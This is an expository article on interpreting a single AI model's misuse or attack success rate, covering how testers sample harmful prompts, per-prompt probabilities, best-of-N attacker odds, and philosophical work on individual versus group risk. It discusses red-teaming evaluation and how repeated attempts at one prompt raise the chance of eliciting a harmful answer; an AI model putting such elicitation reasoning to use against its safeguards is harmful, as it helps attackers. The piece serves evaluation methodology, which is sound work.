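# Interpreting the misuse rate of a single AI model from sampled tests

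## What a misuse rate is and what it might refer to

The misuse rate of an AI model is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measure these rates before a release and often publish them. Academic researchers measure them too, usually under the name "attack success rate". The basic method is to send the model requests it should refuse, such as requests for a phishing email or for help stalking someone, and count how often it complies. Misuse in this sense starts with a person who wants something harmful, so damage that a model does without being asked is treated as a separate problem and tested separately.

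Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67%, give or take 0.73 points, on single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The other 5.33% is an example of a misuse rate. This rate depends on the test as well as the model, just as a car's fuel consumption depends on the test route, but many more factors affect a misuse rate.

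### How testers produce the number

Each test is run on a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. Developers save checkpoints at various points during training. Anthropic calls these "snapshots", and its figure for Fable 5.1 is for the final one. An earlier snapshot could have a different rate.

A training run carries out a training recipe once and produces a checkpoint. The recipe consists of the data, the architecture (the design of the network) and the training procedure. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets and text from other models, followed by further training to make the model behave as an assistant with certain values. A recipe leaves some details to chance, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. A number called the training seed fixes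 those details. Running the same recipe with another training seed would produce a different checkpoint.

Users always interact with a model's weights through a configuration, which covers everything around the weights that affects the answers: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), the tools the model can use, the filters that block some exchanges, and various settings. The 5.33% for Fable 5.1 comes from tests without a system prompt. With a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the same weights gave 0.47%, about an eleventh as much. Anthropic also sells identical weights under two names, with stricter safeguards for Fable and looser ones for Mythos, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer release. A misuse rate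 for "the model" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states the configuration.

The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Suppose that after a request for a phishing email, the model assigns a 98% probability to openings that lead to a refusal and 2% to "Sure". Most answers will be refusals, and roughly one in fifty will begin as compliance. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the temperature, a configuration setting, changes these probabilities; a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. The sampling seed is the number that fixes the random draws for one answer. Since a second answer to the same prompt may differ from the first, testers often ask several times. Anthropic's engineers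 call each attempt a trial and the complete record of it a transcript.

Finally, a judge, which may be a person or a program, labels each transcript as misuse or not. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, uses another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. An answer that fulfils the malicious intent of the request scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and the attack success rate is the average score per request. Many answers fall between the two. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose but gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such cases conservatively, and it counted many of them as failures even where the answer discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge would have produced a lower rate from the same transcripts.

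For a fixed checkpoint, configuration and prompt, the per-prompt probability is the chance that an answer is harmful. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this probability from the luck of a single answer by writing each score as the average score for that question plus a random part that averages out to zero. If the per-prompt probability is 0.02, a harmful answer scores 1 and its random part is 0.98, while a harmless answer scores 0 and its random part is −0.02.

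The request distribution is the population of prompts, each with a weight for how much it counts. Developers fill it differently. Anthropic's test covers its policy areas one by one, whereas OpenAI took challenging requests for its GPT-6 Astra from real use and from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the per-prompt probabilities and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the weights, which add up to 1. Then

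misuse rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Testers do not observe this average directly. They count the harmful answers in a test, and that count is an estimate. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years. That figure is correct for those patients, but doctors want to know the survival rate in the wider population of patients, which is the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go from a loose idea of "safety" to a table of success rates without stating what the rates estimate.

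### Two patterns behind one rate

Suppose a model answers each of 100 equally weighted harmful prompts 10 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The judge labels 20 of the 1,000 answers as misuse, so the measured rate is 2%.

Very different models could have the same misuse rate of 2% over a set of 100 prompts. In pattern A, every prompt has a 2% probability of drawing a harmful answer. In pattern B, two prompts draw a harmful answer every time and the other 98 never do.

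| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt probability | 2% for all 100 prompts | 100% for two prompts, 0% for 98 |
| Misuse rate | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful answers among 1,000 | about 20 | exactly 20 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10 | about 18 | exactly 2 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 tries, with a new random prompt each time | 64% | 64% |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 tries at one prompt | 64% for any prompt | 100% for two prompts, 0% for 98 |

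The patterns differ in the last two rows. In either pattern, a prompt drawn at random from the list has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and over 50 such draws the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Suppose instead that 100 people each pick a different prompt and try it 50 times. In pattern A, about 64 of them will get a harmful answer. In pattern B, two will get one on the first attempt, and the other 98 never will, however many times they try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. If an attacker draws a new harmful request at random for each attempt, every attempt has the same chance of success, equal to the average. Repeated attempts at one request need a separate calculation, because the probability of success varies from request to request.

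Reweighting the prompts also affects the two patterns differently. If the two weak prompts of pattern B make up a tenth of harmful requests in real use instead of a fiftieth, the misuse rate rises from 2% to 10%, although the model has not changed. In pattern A, no reweighting of the 100 prompts changes the rate.

Ten answers per prompt are enough to tell these two extremes apart, because pattern A spreads the harmful answers over about 18 prompts and pattern B concentrates them in two. With only one answer per prompt, either pattern would typically give about two harmful answers on two different prompts, so a reader could not tell which kind of model had produced them. The pattern also affects how large the error bar on the 2% should be.

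Real models fall between patterns A and B, and changing a model's configuration can move it toward one or the other. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, on 100 harmful prompts, collecting 49 answers per prompt under each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single answer stayed close to 20% under nearly all settings and shifted only at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the success probability fell for many prompts and rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. This is a shift from pattern B toward pattern A that the average does not show.

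### Four things that "2%" could describe

People who quote a misuse rate tend to switch between several claims. The narrowest is about a per-prompt probability, the chance that the model will comply the next time it answers a particular prompt. A safety officer makes this claim when they see a request come in and read "2%" as the chance that the model will comply with it. The officer is right in pattern A, but in pattern B the claim is false for every prompt on the list, because none of them has a 2% chance.

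A broader claim concerns this checkpoint's average over a population of requests. This is the misuse rate as defined above, and it has two versions. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a single reported score may be used to measure either "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on one fixed set of test items, or "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar items. In the example, the 100 prompts might be all that anyone cares about, perhaps because a contract lists them. More often they represent thousands of requests that nobody wrote down. Miller bases his statistics on the second version and treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population".

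A misuse rate might also refer to the training recipe. A developer that plans to train again from the same data, or a regulator that wants to approve a method of safety training, needs to know what rates the recipe tends to produce. The estimand is then the average rate over all the checkpoints the recipe could have produced. The 1,000 answers carry much less information about this average than their number suggests, because they all come from one checkpoint. A replicate is an independent repetition of the unit a claim is about. Another answer to the same prompt is a replicate for a claim about that prompt, but a claim about the recipe requires replicates from other training runs, which is why retrained models are needed.

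In the widest reading, 2% describes AI models in general, as in a headline that AI helps with one harmful request in fifty. Results from one model can hardly support that claim. Anthropic's table gives results for five Claude models on the same test without a system prompt, and the harmful share ranges from 2.91% for Claude Mythos 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1. Those models share a developer and appeared one after another, so models from other companies, with different training and different policies on what to refuse, may well differ by more.

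### The worry about a unique model

All four readings treat 2% as a probability or an average of probabilities, which invites an objection when the subject is a single checkpoint. On a common view, a probability is a frequency in a group. An insurer who gives a driver a 2% chance of an accident this year means that about two in a hundred similar drivers have one. The insurer has to choose this group, called the reference class, by age, district or type of car, and different choices give the same driver different probabilities.

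It is hard to say what the group would be for a checkpoint. A company may run thousands of copies of the weights at once, but these are all the same individual, so they don't show how checkpoints vary. Other models from the same developer give the wrong figure, since the four other Claude models in Anthropic's table average a little over 3% and Fable 5.1's rate is 5.33%. These models are also not exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when their order or labels carry no information about their outcomes. Ten answers to one prompt, each from a fresh conversation, plausibly meet that condition, but "Opus 5" and "Fable 5.1" don't, because those labels stand for different weights produced by different training.

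The worry is that a probability for an individual requires a population of individuals like it, and this checkpoint has none because every other checkpoint has different weights. If both premises hold, "2%" is either a tally of 1,000 past answers, with no bearing on the next one, or a statement about some larger class of models that somebody chose, and neither is a probability that belongs to this checkpoint. More testing would not help, because even a million more answers would still come from one checkpoint. Critics of risk scores in medicine and criminal justice have long made a similar argument about patients and defendants, who are also unique.

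## Why a group frequency does not fix an individual's risk

Doctors and parole boards often take a frequency from a group and apply it to one person. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie, explaining her preventive double mastectomy, wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number apparently came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated 55% to 65% for women with a harmful mutation in the gene that Jolie named. All of these numbers are for groups. Jolie added that the risk is different for each woman, and if that is so, her own risk may differ from the group's frequency.

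### The reference class problem

An insurer can give one driver several accident probabilities because every person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The logician John Venn described this problem in 1866. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949 (Devanesan, 2023, *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*).

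*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with the example of a rodeo where 99% of attendees did not pay. The share was 10% among former Boy Scouts and 33% among Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout, so the chance that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which class we use. Taking the narrowest class that fits him doesn't help, because he is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo and we don't know whether he paid.

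This problem affects people who define probability as a frequency. Richard von Mises, a leading frequency theorist, accepted that a group's frequency does not fix an individual's risk, and called it "total nonsense" to name any particular value as that risk. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other interpretations of probability face versions of the same problem. If a probability is a degree of belief, and the only requirement is that a person's beliefs fit together, someone may be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow as long as they are 1% confident that it won't, and numbers like that cannot guide a doctor. If evidence has to constrain the belief, we need to know which evidence to use, so we again have to choose between classes.

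### Valid models that disagree about one patient

Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, collected evidence that this happens in hospitals. In the clearest case, Lemeshow and colleagues used two models to predict death among 11,320 intensive care patients. The models did about equally well on the two usual tests, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients with a forecast of 20% die. It discriminates well if patients who die tend to have higher forecasts than patients who survive.

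The average difference between the two forecasts was only one percentage point, but they differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. This is probably because the models used different information. One used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they shared only coma, creatinine and blood oxygen. Steyerberg and colleagues applied four models of death after a heart attack to 40,830 patients and similarly found that models of similar validity agreed poorly about individuals.

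Stern uses a small example to explain how this can happen. Suppose that three of six patients will die, and that a method splits the six into a high-risk half, in which two die, and a low-risk half, in which one dies. The high-risk half can contain any two of the three dying patients and any one of the three survivors, so nine splits are possible. All nine have the same calibration and discrimination, yet each patient who will die is in the high-risk half in six of them and in the low-risk half in the other three.

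Stern concludes that people do not have one true risk, and that doctors should speak of the probability of a heart attack given a certain list of risk factors. The evidence does not quite prove that no true risk exists, since two rough models could disagree because each misses it by a different amount. The nine divisions do show that calibration and discrimination cannot identify such a risk, because methods that assign patients differently can pass both tests equally well. Lemeshow and colleagues considered the models good enough for comparing hospitals or balancing the groups in a clinical trial, but not for deciding on the care of a particular patient.

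### From repeated trials to one person

Whether an individual risk exists depends partly on what a probability is. The statistician Philip Dawid, whose analysis is the starting point for several later authors, divides theories of probability into group and individual views. On a group view, a probability is a proportion in a population or a frequency in an endless series. Individual views assign it to a single event, perhaps as somebody's degree of belief or as a physical tendency. Dawid then tries to derive individual probabilities from group ones.

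The easiest case is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time over a very long series. A frequency theorist may use 30% as the probability of heads on the next toss if the tosses are repetitions of the same thing under identical conditions. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief needs only to regard the tosses as exchangeable, which means giving the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads and tails, such as HHTTHTH and HTHHTHT.

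Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the tosses were independent in this person's eyes, 75 heads in the first 100 would not change their probability for the next toss, and normally it should. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series as exchangeable must reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown long-run frequency *p*. The probability that they give to a particular sequence of *n* tosses with *k* heads is

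P = ∫₀¹ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*F*(*p*)

where *F* describes how they spread their belief over the possible values of *p*. If they learned *p*, they would treat every toss as an independent event with that probability. If they start out with all values of *p* equally likely, 75 heads in 100 tosses raise their probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 76/102, or about 74.5%.

De Finetti's theorem can justify using a group's frequency to judge an individual, even when the group's members differ. An examiner who knows that some students are brilliant and others are not, but doesn't know which, can treat their results as exchangeable. If 20% of students fail in the long run, 20% is a sensible probability of failure for any one of them, including a student called Karl. But if the examiner learns that Karl is particularly bright, 20% is no longer a sensible probability for him, even though the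 group's failure rate is still 20%. The examiner can no longer treat Karl's result as exchangeable with the others, because exchangeability depends on what a person knows.

Dawid extends the example to many exams and asks for the risk that Karl will fail statistics. Suppose that Karl fails 5% of his other exams and that 40% of the other students fail statistics. Someone who regards Karl's exams as exchangeable has a good reason to answer 5%, while someone who regards the students as exchangeable has an equally good reason to answer 40%. Neither answer uses both facts. A better one would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, but the two frequencies alone don't determine how.

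If Karl can resit the statistics exam as often as he likes, we could also take his risk of failing to be the share of his own attempts at it that he fails. This share already reflects both his ability and the exam's difficulty, and data about other students or other exams would not change it. It seems to be the best candidate for Karl's real risk.

Dawid uses an urn to show why even this may be wrong for a first attempt. The urn starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a fail. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour, so every pass makes later passes more likely, as it might for a student who gains confidence. The draws are exchangeable. For example, red then green has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, and so does green then red. As de Finetti's theorem requires, the share of red draws settles at some value in the long run. But that value is equally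 likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing in the urn at the start determines it. Two urns with identical contents would almost certainly settle at different shares because their early draws came out differently.

The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, whatever the long-run share turns out to be. The two ways of thinking agree for betting, because the average of all the possible long-run shares is also 1/2, but they disagree about what the risk is. We can at least count the balls in an urn, whereas nothing in Karl corresponds to them. The same doubt applies to criminal careers, in which one offence may make another more likely. A person's lifetime rate of offending would then be partly a result of the early offences, so it would be odd to call it the risk the person had before committing any.

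Many important events cannot be repeated even once. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can use the death rate of people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. There is little evidence that this rate would settle towards a limit that could be called Sam's "deep" risk as the insurer added more details. Such evidence is hard to collect, because each detail shrinks the group until only Sam is left.

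The limit might also be useless, because with enough information about the thumb, the coin and the air, the result of a toss could be fully predictable, and the deep probability of heads would be 0 or 1. Dawid doubts that anyone who talks about a coin's probability has such detailed information in mind. Perhaps the probability would stabilise at a less extreme value before the information became that detailed, but Dawid finds this idea vague even for coins and sees no justification for assuming it for Sam.

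### A margin of error for one person

In a dispute over violence risk scores, researchers confused this problem with ordinary sampling error. Forensic psychologists use scoring tools to estimate how likely an offender is to become violent, based on data from people with similar scores. In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) calculated 95% confidence intervals for groups and individuals on two popular tools, and argued that the margins of error for individuals were enormous.

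They explained their reasoning with a card game. A dealer turns over one card from an ordinary deck, and the player loses if it is a diamond, so the player should win 75% of the time. They calculated a 95% interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, 72% to 78% for 1,000, 66% to 82% for 100, and 12% to 99% for a single deal.

These numbers come from Wilson's method, a standard formula for estimating an unknown rate from an observed share *s* in *n* trials:

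(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Putting in *s* = 0.75 and *n* = 1 does give 12% to 99%. But the observed share of wins in one deal can only be 0% or 100%. There is also nothing to estimate, because 39 of the 52 cards win and the chance of winning is exactly 75% on every deal. Dawid and his co-author Peter Imrey therefore regard the calculation as a misuse of the method. Hart and colleagues are right that the player cannot be confident of winning a single deal, but the 75% already accounts for that uncertainty, so putting an interval around it counts the uncertainty twice.

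A confidence interval for a risk score should reflect the limited data behind the estimated rate. For example, one tool's software might report that a person has a 26% likelihood of violence in the next several months, with an interval of 20% to 32%. Data on about 200 people would give an interval of that width. The interval would be the same for everyone in the category, because it describes how well we know the category's rate.

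Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, also criticizes the individual margins. Dawid complains that the debate as a whole has largely avoided asking what an individual risk means. Testing 20,000 people instead of 200 would shrink the interval to about a percentage point, but we still wouldn't know whether a particular offender resembles the others in the category. That worry is sound, but it is the reference class problem, which a confidence interval does not measure.

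### Risk as a physical tendency

One reply to the critics is that an individual has a risk in the same way that a lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever swallows it, even if nobody ever does. The philosopher Karl Popper called such tendencies propensities. On his view, a coin and the way someone tosses it have a propensity to produce heads, and long-run frequencies are evidence of that propensity.

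Propensity accounts of probability face a technical obstacle known as Humphreys's paradox. If Monday's weather has a propensity to produce rain on Tuesday, the rules of probability also define the probability of Monday's weather given Tuesday's rain, but Tuesday's rain has no propensity to produce Monday's weather. Some philosophers, such as Donald Gillies, assign propensities only to long series and treat single-case probabilities as degrees of belief, which doesn't give patients the answer they wanted, a propensity for their own case. Mauricio Suárez keeps single-case propensities but ties each one to the particular conditions that generate the outcome. On this view, a frequency can test a person's propensity only in a population where those conditions are suitably alike.

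Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that doctors talk as if patients had propensities. When they tell a patient that a statin, a cholesterol drug, lowers the risk of a heart attack, they mean that the drug changes something in the patient. Fuller doubts that the evidence supports this way of talking. A heart attack usually happens when a fatty plaque in an artery ruptures and a clot blocks the blood, and it is not obvious that this mechanism involves chance. If it doesn't, everyone's propensity is 0 or 1. Even if it does, the average may be far from most individual values, since the frequency of heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% in common subgroups of patients.

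Fuller also points out that medical studies do not examine propensities directly. We can find a die's propensity to land on grey by inspecting the die and seeing that three of its 100 faces are grey. A study that finds 3 heart attacks per 100 patients is more like counting 3 grey balls in an urn of 100. If we then draw a ball without looking at it, the 3% comes from the other balls, not from any property of the ball we drew.

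Physics may still supply objective probabilities in some cases. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, defines them as the long-run frequencies that almost all starting conditions of a physical system would produce. Hubert accepts that other theories must account for some ordinary talk about probability. That may well include talk about a patient's risk of a heart attack, since nobody can derive this risk from the physics of the patient's body.

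### Risk as a degree of belief

Fuller proposes reading a patient's risk as the degree of belief a rational doctor should have, given the evidence. In Fuller's example, 3% of untreated patients have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 2% of patients on a statin. A doctor who knows nothing else relevant about the patient should be 3% confident of a heart attack without the drug and 2% confident with it. Comparing the two is enough to decide on treatment and requires no claim about a hidden property of the patient.

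The drug could lower the risk from 3% to 2% in different ways. It might prevent a heart attack in one patient in a hundred and leave the other 99 as they were, as people often assume. Or it might prevent a heart attack in 3% of patients and cause one in 2%. On this reading, the two degrees of belief are the same in either case, so the doctor can use them without knowing which is true.

Devanesan replies that calling the answer a degree of belief does not settle which rate the doctor should adopt. Doctors usually know more about a patient than a single frequency. A woman in the population with a 3% rate may also be a smoker with diabetes, or an athlete. The doctor cannot simply add up the separate effects, because causes can interact. Two drugs that both help may reinforce each other, cancel out or do harm when a patient takes them together. Devanesan argues that without evidence about these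 interactions, the doctor has no procedure for arriving at a rational degree of belief.

Both have a point, because they answer different questions. Fuller explains what the doctor's 3% means, while Devanesan asks why it should be 3% and not 10%. Fuller concedes that part of the problem remains, since the number still comes from a population and not from facts particular to the patient. Devanesan proposes building better models of what causes the outcome, using group frequencies as evidence. A doctor would still have to choose which facts to treat as relevant, but the models would give reasons for that choice.

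### Testing forecasts against outcomes

Dawid also starts from individual probabilities rather than deriving them from a group. He supposes that a forecaster has somehow assigned a probability to every individual case, and asks how well the forecasts fit what happens. This test doesn't require anyone to know the true probabilities, or even to believe that they exist.

The simplest check on a forecaster is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency, but it is easy to pass. Suppose it rains every other day, on the odd-numbered days. A forecaster who always announces 50% passes, and so does one who correctly announces 0% or 100% each day. Looking only at days with a 50% forecast doesn't reveal a problem with the first forecaster either, since it rains on half of them. Looking only at odd-numbered days does, because it rains on all of them while the forecast is still 50%.

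Dawid's strictest check requires the average forecast to match the frequency of rain in every selection of days that someone could make from the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two rainy days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this check, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the series goes on. This largely answers Stern, because although two models with similar overall calibration can disagree widely about individuals, they cannot keep doing so if both pass every check on the same information.

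The result has limits that matter for a single patient. It holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of people and still pass. In general, no formula can produce forecasts that pass whatever happens. The agreed values also depend on the forecaster's information. A forecaster who knows only about past rain may give 40% on many days, while one who also knows the wind and temperature will give those days different values that average 40%. For the same reason, probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense even in a deterministic world, as long as the forecaster lacks the information that would settle the outcome.

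Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, found a version that works with limited data by using the disagreement between two models to improve both. For example, among patients for whom model A gives a risk more than 20 points higher than model B does, A's forecasts might average 50% and B's 20%. If 30% of these patients die, both models are wrong about the group. Lowering A's forecasts for the group by 20 points and raising B's by 10 makes both averages correct. It also reduces the squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) within the group by 0.2² = 0.04 for A and 0.1² = 0.01 for B.

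The same step can then be applied to the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces an error that cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, with the models nearly agreeing about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate, leaving out constant factors, that about 34,000 cases would bring two reasonably good models within 5 points of each other for 95% of people, with 95% confidence. Hospitals could collect that many cases. The disagreement between Lemeshow's two models is therefore useful as well as troubling, because the outcomes of the patients they disagreed on can show where each model needs correcting.

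Roth and colleagues stress that agreement between models does not guarantee truth. Suppose that in one world every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked half of all days at random before time began, made rain certain on those and ruled it out on the rest. Records of rain would look the same in both worlds, and two forecasters who always announce 50% would agree in both. The models also still differ on some people, such as Kasey, an imaginary man whom Roth and colleagues place in the last 1%. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. Because there are few people like Kasey, they suggest that an institution could refer these cases to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable forecast.

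Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives up the search for a true individual value. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method that reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. Jolie's doctors reduced her to a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a rate. Even the 1/6 for a die depends on ignoring how someone throws it. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, using information that other gamblers left out.

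Höltgen argues that such numbers are useful because they add up correctly. If the forecasts for a set of days sum to 30, it should rain on 30 of them. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 3. With a forecast of *p*, your expected annoyance is 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without it, so you should carry it whenever *p* is above 25%. If the forecasts add up correctly both for the days above 25% and for the days below, you can calculate your total annoyance over the year exactly from the forecasts, without knowing a true probability for any single day.

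A method's good forecasting record is also some evidence of how well it will do in the future. Höltgen shows that if a method's forecasts are too high by 20 points on average across a population, the average error will be under 5 points in at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases, and in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. A good record is evidence about future cases only if the sample is unbiased and those cases resemble the population.

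### When a group frequency can stand for an individual

A group's frequency is a reasonable probability to assign to one of its members if the person using it knows nothing relevant to the outcome that distinguishes that member from the rest. A doctor who knows a patient's family history should take it into account unless they have a reason to think it makes no difference. The sample used to calculate the frequency should also be representative of the group and large enough for the decision.

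Members of a group can have different risks. Suppose that 10% of students always fail a certain exam and the other 90% never do. For a student we know nothing about, 10% is the right probability of failing the first attempt. After that attempt we know which kind of student this is, so 10% is wrong for the second. A group frequency is therefore suitable for one draw from the group, but we should rely more on an individual's own record as it accumulates, provided that earlier attempts do not change later ones. Karl can build up such a record by resitting his exam, but Sam cannot build up a record of deaths, because a person dies only once.

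For people like Sam, the best available check is the forecaster's record with other people. That record has to cover the distinctions that matter for the decision. If a parole board releases everyone with a forecast below 20%, an accurate average over all prisoners is not enough. The board should check the forecasts separately above and below 20%, and for any group in which a mistake would do more harm.

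Someone also has to decide what information to use. Dawid considers a prisoner who is up for parole. A forecaster who uses everything about the prisoner might make a sharper forecast, but would have few similar cases to test it against. Using only a short list of characteristics makes the forecast cruder but much easier to check. Dawid thinks this trade may be worth making in court, and that a statute could set the list. A prisoner could then appeal on the ground that the forecast left out something relevant, but would have to make a good case for it.

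## The chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt

The per-prompt probability is the easiest of the four readings of "2%" to defend because a tester can send a checkpoint the same prompt a thousand times, whereas nobody can observe Sam's next 12 months more than once. Once the checkpoint, configuration and prompt are fixed, the weights and the sampling software determine this probability before anyone collects an answer.

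### Adding up the harmful answers

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, set out formally how a model builds an answer token by token, until the sampler (the software that makes the random draws) picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

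P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The weights determine every factor, so they also determine the product. Now let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the judge counts answer *y* as harmful and 0 if not. The per-prompt probability is the sum over all possible answers:

*p*(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *h*(*y*)

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt the "query risk", and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "elicitation probability".

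To see how the sum works, suppose a model can write only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and every answer is exactly two tokens long. The first token is "yes" 10% of the time. The second is "yes" with probability 11% after a "yes" and 1% after a "no". The judge counts an answer as harmful if it ends in "yes", because that ending means agreement to help.

| Answer *y* | Calculation | P(*y* \| *x*) | *h*(*y*) |
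|---|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 0.10 × 0.11 | 0.011 | 1 |
| yes no | 0.10 × 0.89 | 0.089 | 0 |
| no yes | 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.009 | 1 |
| no no | 0.90 × 0.99 | 0.891 | 0 |

The probabilities of the two harmful answers add up to 0.020, so *p*(*x*) is 2%. The first token alone is a poor guide to harm, since most answers that open with "yes" end in a refusal and nearly half of the harmful ones open with "no". *p*(*x*) also depends on the judge's rule, and would be 10.9% if "yes no" counted as harmful too.

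A real model has far too many possible answers to list; a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens per answer allow more than 10²⁵⁶⁰. The sum still has a definite value, and anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate its individual terms exactly. Jones and colleagues did this for several Anthropic models, using specific sentences that contained instructions for making dangerous substances. Each calculation takes one pass through the network and no sampling. The probability of a single harmful sentence is only a lower bound on *p*(*x*), because other wordings would also be harmful. Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones estimates the whole sum but takes more computation.

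A tester with access to the model's weights can inspect the model directly, as Fuller would inspect a die, but medicine has no equivalent of this first method.

### Repetition under identical conditions

Karl's repeated attempts at one exam came closest to a real individual risk, but in *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) doubted even that case because one result might affect the next. People almost never repeat anything under identical conditions. Karl, for example, remembers the questions, gets tired and grows older.

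A checkpoint does not have these problems. Writing an answer does not change its weights, and its input in a new conversation contains nothing from earlier attempts. Only the sampling seed changes. This is like returning each ball to Dawid's urn after it is drawn and adding no others, so early draws cannot change the long-run share. That share settles at *p*(*x*), which we could in principle have calculated before the first draw.

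This also answers the reference class problem for a single prompt. The relevant class is all the answers that this checkpoint, in this configuration, would give to this prompt, and there can be many of them even if the checkpoint is unique. Results from other models or other prompts might help someone guess *p*(*x*) before testing, but they don't affect its value.

Testers have to create these conditions deliberately. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, open a new client with no previous context for every run of a prompt. They admit that when a model is closed and reachable only over the internet, nobody outside the company can verify that the runs are independent. The provider might return a stored answer, for example, or replace the weights without changing the model's name. If a chat service carried memories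 from one conversation to the next, the runs would also no longer be repeats of the same test.

### Whether the chance is only ignorance of the seed

The sampler is a computer program that gets its random numbers from a seed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the exact answer can be computed from the model, the prompt and those random numbers. Someone who knows the seed could predict whether the next answer will be harmful. On this view, the true probability is either 0 or 1, and the tester says 2% only because they don't know which.

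Suppose the sampler in the toy model draws a number between 0 and 1 for each token, *u*₁ for the first and *u*₂ for the second, and picks "yes" if the number is low enough. The answer is harmful if *u*₁ is below 0.10 and *u*₂ is below 0.11, or if *u*₁ is at least 0.10 and *u*₂ is below 0.01. If we draw all possible pairs as a unit square, the harmful pairs fill two rectangles with a total area of 0.02. Learning the seed tells us which point in the square the sampler draws, but the harmful area is still 2% of the square because it depends on the weights and the sampler, not on what anyone knows.

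*p*(*x*) is the share of possible random draws that lead to a harmful answer, which here is 2%. Any one seed determines whether the answer is harmful, but for anyone who doesn't know the seed, 2% is also the right degree of belief that the next answer will be harmful.

The same objection arises for Dawid's coin, where it is hard to say how much detail about the toss should count. The question is easier for a language model because engineers have already separated the weights from the source of random numbers, so we can hold the weights fixed and vary the random numbers.

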